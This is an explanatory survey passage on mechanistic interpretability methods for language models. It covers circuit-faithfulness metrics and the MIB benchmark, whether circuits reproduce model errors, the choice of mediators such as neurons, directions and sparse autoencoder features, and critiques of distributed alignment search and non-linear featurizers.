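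A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favor the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves describe two flaws in the measure. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others. The area is also computed on a linear size scale, so half of the range it covers lies between 50% and 100% of the model. A random ordering scores about 0.25 from that half because the circuit eventually includes everything. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges, which people might be able to study, hardly affect the score unless their faithfulness is far above 1.

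In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared MAttr with a new method, JuntaLearner, on all 12 combinations. JuntaLearner patches sets of components together, learns which sets do the most damage, and gradually reduces the size of the sets. The comparison used whole components, so both methods' scores may differ from those on the edge-level leaderboard. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from overshooting, but JuntaLearner did much better on CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, an average CMD of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge orderings average 0.72, so a method can lead on CPR and do worse than chance on CMD.

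JuntaLearner's score of 0.24 is much worse than the 0.07 that EAP-IG reaches with edges (lower is better), though the 0.24 comes from a single untuned run and uses components, which are a coarser unit than edges.

The same researchers propose another summary, which caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. This gives much more weight to small circuits, such as one with 1% of the components. They compare an early curve, which is high even for tiny circuits, with a late curve, which shows no recovery below about 1% of the components but rises above 1 for larger circuits. The late curve scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, while the early curve scores better on the new measure (0.76 to 0.59). On the benchmark's faithfulness curves, MAttr does better under the new measure because its circuits recover the behavior at smaller sizes.

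They also measured how much removing a circuit damages performance on its own task, and how much of that damage remains after subtracting the average damage to other tasks. The benchmark includes neither measure. On a separate set of 15 model-task combinations, JuntaLearner with one fixed configuration per model scored 0.48 on the second measure, against 0.36 for MAttr and 0.20 for EAP-IG. Patching each head exactly and ranking by signed effect scored 0.47, so JuntaLearner's advantage over that older method is small. MAttr and JuntaLearner each tend to do best on the kind of test they were trained for. During training, MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

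### Whether the more faithful circuit is the better one

All of these summaries are based on the assumption that, of two circuits the same size, the more faithful one is the better account of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by running four methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and one that learns which edges to keep) 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four of the tasks have circuits that people found by hand, and ten come from InterpBench.

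They then compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same method. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its whole output distribution matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, how often it named a later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

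On the four tasks with circuits found by hand, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method, and the rate was highest for EAP-IG. Scoring by differences in logits or probabilities gave similar overall rates. But in the misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness favored did worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two prompts in a hundred, and many of these pairs were close to ties.

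Failures were larger under other ablations. When the researchers calculated faithfulness with zero ablation, it misranked 41% of pairs, and the average loss for one method was nearly 12 points. But they still measured the circuits' answers under patching from other prompts, so some of the increase may reflect the mismatch between the two ablations.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation. Components inside a circuit receive inputs from components outside it, and replacing those inputs makes the circuit compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. One circuit may be less affected by the replacements than another.

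To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and calculated faithfulness again. In 96 pairs, some choice of connections reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on the others. Restoring 80% of the candidate connections brings either circuit close to the intact model, so a reversal at that level is weak evidence. In 60 pairs, though, restoring about 5% was enough, typically the inputs to a single component, and this is better evidence.

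The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful, but it cannot show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism, because the standard for judging the better circuit also comes from running it with everything else patched. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a circuit may match the model's answers without using its mechanism. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

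### The model's mistakes

In the second sense of a circuit, the one behind CMD, a circuit should also reproduce the model's failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from a largely overlapping team, tested whether circuits do this. With GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task under mean ablation, circuits from four sources agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test but reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

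An average can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. In one of the study's test sets, GPT-2 small made 225 mistakes in 26,000 prompts. A circuit could answer all 225 of those prompts correctly and still have nearly the same average logit difference as the model, which would make its CMD close to 0.

Rarity does not fully explain the gap, which also appears where errors are common. Gemma-2 gets 38% of the training questions wrong on the harder ARC set. On the test questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Models also tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on ARC shrank and one disappeared, but the gaps on the indirect-object task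 remained.

They then searched for what the hand-found circuit was missing. Adding back 63 combinations of attention head and position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement by only 0.41 points on the prompts the model got right. So the omitted heads had a systematic effect. Wang and colleagues' circuit may be a good account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name but explain little about why it sometimes picks the wrong one.

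The benchmark also does not score explanations of what a circuit's parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar datasets test only where a circuit is, and builds a separate test for such explanations, again using InterpBench models.

Mueller and colleagues regard a benchmark as a claim about what matters in a field, and they expect to revise this one as researchers' views of what matters change. The results from 2026 suggest that the benchmark could limit the credit for overshooting, give more weight to small circuits, and score separately the prompts a model gets wrong.

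## Mediators: which parts of a model an explanation should refer to

A faithful circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks may explain little, since a single head or block often performs several functions. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues sort research by mediator instead of by method, because the mediator limits what any method can find. Two studies that use single neurons as mediators share the same weaknesses, even if their search methods differ.

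For the journal version, Mueller and colleagues changed the subtitle to *Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis* and judged mediators by four criteria. An explanation should be small, general, faithful and selective (covering only the phenomenon in question). The first three resemble their criteria for circuits. No mediator is best on all four criteria.

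### From whole layers to directions

| Mediator | Number in GPT-2 small | Usual search | Human readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | Test each one | Poor |
| Attention head | 144 | Test each one | Usually poor, because most heads have several roles |
| Neuron | 9,216, counting one vector per layer | Test each one, or estimate effects from gradients | Often poor |
| Set of neurons | About 10²³¹ per layer | Greedy search or learned masks | Sometimes better than single neurons |
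| Direction | Infinite | Train a probe or a sparse autoencoder | Often good |
| Subspace (several directions) | Infinite | Train on a hypothesis | Good if the hypothesis is right |
| Non-linear feature | Infinite | Few established methods | Little studied |

Whole layers are easy to test, but researchers learn little from testing them. All the information the model uses has to pass through every layer, so replacing a layer's entire output with its output on another input makes the model give the same answer as it would for that other input.

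Neurons are much finer units, but many of them respond to unrelated things, such as animal names, capitalized words and one-digit numbers. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, and represents dogs as (1, 0), capital letters as (−0.5, 0.87) and numbers as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so no single label fits it. The three directions are still distinct, so later components can detect which concept is present. But this works only if few concepts are active at once. If two occur together, the reading along each one's direction falls from 1 to 0.5, and if all three do, the activations cancel to zero.

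A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, with the same weights on every input. It can match a single concept even when no single neuron does. But these weights are not part of the model, so researchers have to learn them from data, and the resulting direction may reflect the procedure used to learn it as much as the model.

Models may not represent every concept as a single direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and small recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one step at a time) can store information in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Mueller and colleagues consider such features understudied.

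### Matching the mediator to the goal

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the right mediator depends on the researcher's goal. One of their examples is a model that answers multiple-choice questions.

When someone needs to explain a model's behavior to predict when it will fail, but has no theory of how it works, the survey recommends starting with directions found by an unsupervised method, which needs no labels or hypothesis. Such a method may find something nobody expected. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, one team looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Another team later found that the model represents pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which switches every turn. However, people or another language model must label the directions afterward, and the model being studied may not use them.

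The survey recommends learning a subspace when a researcher wants to verify a hypothesis, such as that the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept. The subspace is trained on pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness. This search can find only what the researcher has already thought of, and if it fails, it does not show what was wrong with the hypothesis.

Someone who wants to correct particular wrong answers mainly needs to find where in the model they arise. Testing every layer, head or neuron may be enough, and gradient methods such as EAP-IG make this faster. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the places these tests identify are not always the best ones to edit.

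This advice is sensible, but much of it rests on studies that each compared a few mediators by its own method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark allows a more systematic comparison for the second goal, verifying a hypothesis.

### Swapping the carried digit

In the benchmark's causal variable track, the hypothesis is a small algorithm with named variables. For addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries 1 if the total is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. Researchers then test whether some part of the model's activations plays the role of the carry.

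In 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Working through 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 makes the tens digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer 32. To test the model in the same way, the experimenter runs it on 17 + 25 but sets the features thought to represent the carry to their values from 30 + 47. If these features represent the carry, the model should answer 32. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean that it transferred the whole sum.

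Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [M(b; F ← F(c)) = A(b; X ← X(c))]

Here b is the original input, c is the counterfactual input and n is the number of pairs. A is the algorithm's answer on b with variable X set to its value on c, and M is the model's answer on b with features F set to their values on c. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs that the model answers correctly without intervention, so a high IIA is not evidence about the model's mistakes.

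The choice of pairs also affects the score. Half the addition pairs are random, and swapping the carry should change the answer in about half of those. In the remaining pairs, such as 17 + 75 paired with 11 + 71, the swap should always change the answer. A swap that never changed the answer would therefore score about 25%.

### Three ways to choose the features

Before the swap, a featurizer converts the activation vector into new coordinates, called features. After the swap, the experimenter converts the result back to the original coordinates and continues running the model.

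Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the vector. Suppose the sum of two neurons encodes the carry and their difference encodes something else. The neurons have the values (4, 2) on the original input and (1, 3) on the counterfactual. Swapping only the sum changes it from 6 to 4 and keeps the difference at 2, which gives (3, 1). Swapping whole neurons can't produce these values. DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swaps along them give the answers the algorithm predicts.

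A learned mask keeps the model's original coordinates, which are its neurons, and training determines which of them to swap. The training target is the same as for DAS, but the mask can only select existing neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without any hypothesis. From an activation vector h it computes features f, and from these an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

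ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. There are many more features than neurons, but training keeps most features at zero on any given input while making ĥ as close to h as possible. Mueller and colleagues took public SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and learned a mask over their features. The comparison between SAE features and neurons therefore uses the same selection method for both.

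### The benchmark's results

The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Causal variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
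| Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Letter of the right choice, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The city results come from RAVEL, an older benchmark that Mueller and colleagues incorporated. Replacing Paris's continent with Tokyo's should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but not the answer to a question about its language. Half the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not affect, so doing nothing would score about 50%. By that standard, every method's average for country is unimpressive. The averages include layers where the swap may come too early or too late to work, but DAS also leads on all three attributes in its best layer.

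The color questions are used to test two variables, the position and the letter of the right choice. Suppose the right answer is the fourth choice in the original question and the second in the counterfactual, which also uses different letters. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce the letter of the original question's second choice, while swapping in its letter should produce the letter of the counterfactual's right answer. Swapping the whole vector scores 100% on the letter in the best layer, probably because the activations just before the answer contain little else that matters. It does much worse on average because it cannot separate the letter from the position.

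No method did better than chance at finding the carry in Gemma-2, and even DAS found only a weak signal in Llama-3.1. The models may differ because Llama-3.1 treats a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly, and a low score is consistent with either. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models add numbers using trigonometry, which would make the schoolbook algorithm the wrong hypothesis.

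The benchmark also showed that units smaller than an attention head can be useful, even in the circuit researchers know best, which identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Some heads in this circuit send two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. Assigning whole heads to each signal gave mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. DAS, which could use directions within the heads, reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08.

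### Are sparse autoencoders the wrong tool?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for finding known causal variables. That DAS beats both is weak evidence against SAEs, since DAS builds its directions from the hypothesis and trains them on the measure used to score it. Mueller and colleagues themselves treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. The comparison with neurons is fairer, and SAEs lose it clearly on the multiple-choice variables and narrowly on most city attributes. (The color task has only about 100 training examples, which may be too few to choose well among so many features.)

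But SAEs are meant to reveal concepts that nobody has named, and the benchmark has none of these. An SAE could isolate a city's country poorly and still give a researcher the first hint that a model tracks "my pieces" in Othello.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), whose authors include Mueller, tests whether SAE features are specific to individual concepts. The researchers controlled how strongly concepts such as sentiment, topic and tense were correlated in the data, then examined several concepts at once. Each feature typically corresponded to no more than one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Yet changing a feature generally affected several concepts. Much as with probes, a feature can look specific when a researcher observes it but not when the researcher intervenes on it.

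*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether SAEs are needed to get small circuits. Earlier work had found that SAE circuits reached the same faithfulness as neuron circuits with far fewer units. The new study found that the neurons inside MLP blocks give circuits about as sparse as SAE features do, and that roughly 100 of these neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. The benchmark's masks use a different kind of neuron, an entry of the vector passed from layer to layer. MLP blocks apply a non-linear function to each of their internal neurons separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Neurons in one part of a model may therefore be good mediators even if those in another part are not.

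### When the featurizer does the work

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods. By using a non-linear projection in training, the team improved on the DAS scores for Llama-3.1 from 75 to about 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to about 70 for its country, and from 63 to about 72 for its language. The model may represent these attributes in a way that a rotation cannot fully capture, or the more flexible featurizer may be producing the right answers by itself.

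Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the second explanation is always possible in principle. Their argument allows the featurizer to be any function that someone can reverse exactly, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Different inputs produce different activation vectors. The vector for 17 + 25 therefore identifies the input completely, even if the model never computes a carry.
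2. The featurizer can act as a lookup table. It recognizes the vector for 17 + 25, works out that the carry is 1, and writes 1 into a coordinate of its own.
3. The experimenter replaces that coordinate with the 0 from 30 + 47.
4. For every possible answer, some activation vector makes the model give it. When converting back, the featurizer can choose a vector that makes the model answer 32.

The swap gives the predicted answer, but the featurizer, rather than the model, did the carrying. The same construction works for any algorithm that solves the task and whose steps fit into the network's layers, so several incompatible algorithms could each reach a perfect IIA. The proof also assumes that the model solves the task and that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.

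The proof shows only that such a featurizer exists. Gradient descent might never find it, but in experiments it often did. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear featurizers on the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesized variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. IIA reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

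The non-linear featurizers worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names absent from training. They had apparently learned about particular names instead of a general variable. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control, and the benchmark's private test set for indirect objects already uses held-out names.

Sutter and colleagues point to other controls from research on probing, which faced the same problem. Researchers can train the featurizer on a meaningless variable, as Hewitt and Liang did with random labels, and see whether it scores just as well. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already applied this control to causal methods in 2024. Researchers can also report how accuracy rises with the featurizer's complexity, or run the same featurizer on an untrained model. None of these controls shows how much complexity is acceptable, and probing researchers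 never settled that question.

The simplest response is to allow only linear featurizers. This restriction may have excluded little so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The Othello model once seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers found a linear representation when they labeled the pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's". But most searches have used linear methods, which would tend to miss non-linear variables.

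Linear featurizers can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add a neuron that encodes whether the subject is male or female. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Suppose its value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and positive for plural. DAS can choose the diagonal between these two directions. Copying the value along that diagonal from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" raises both coordinates by 3, from (−3, −1) to (0, 2). The verb becomes "are", so the model appears to make verbs plural after female subjects.

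The swap works by linking a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In experiments on agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found that DAS could learn such links with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had argued in 2024, in reply to a similar objection, that an intervention is not necessarily flawed because it uses directions the model doesn't normally use. That defense is reasonable if the aim is to control the output, but it doesn't help explain how the model produces its verbs, because the unmodified model never uses the added neuron.
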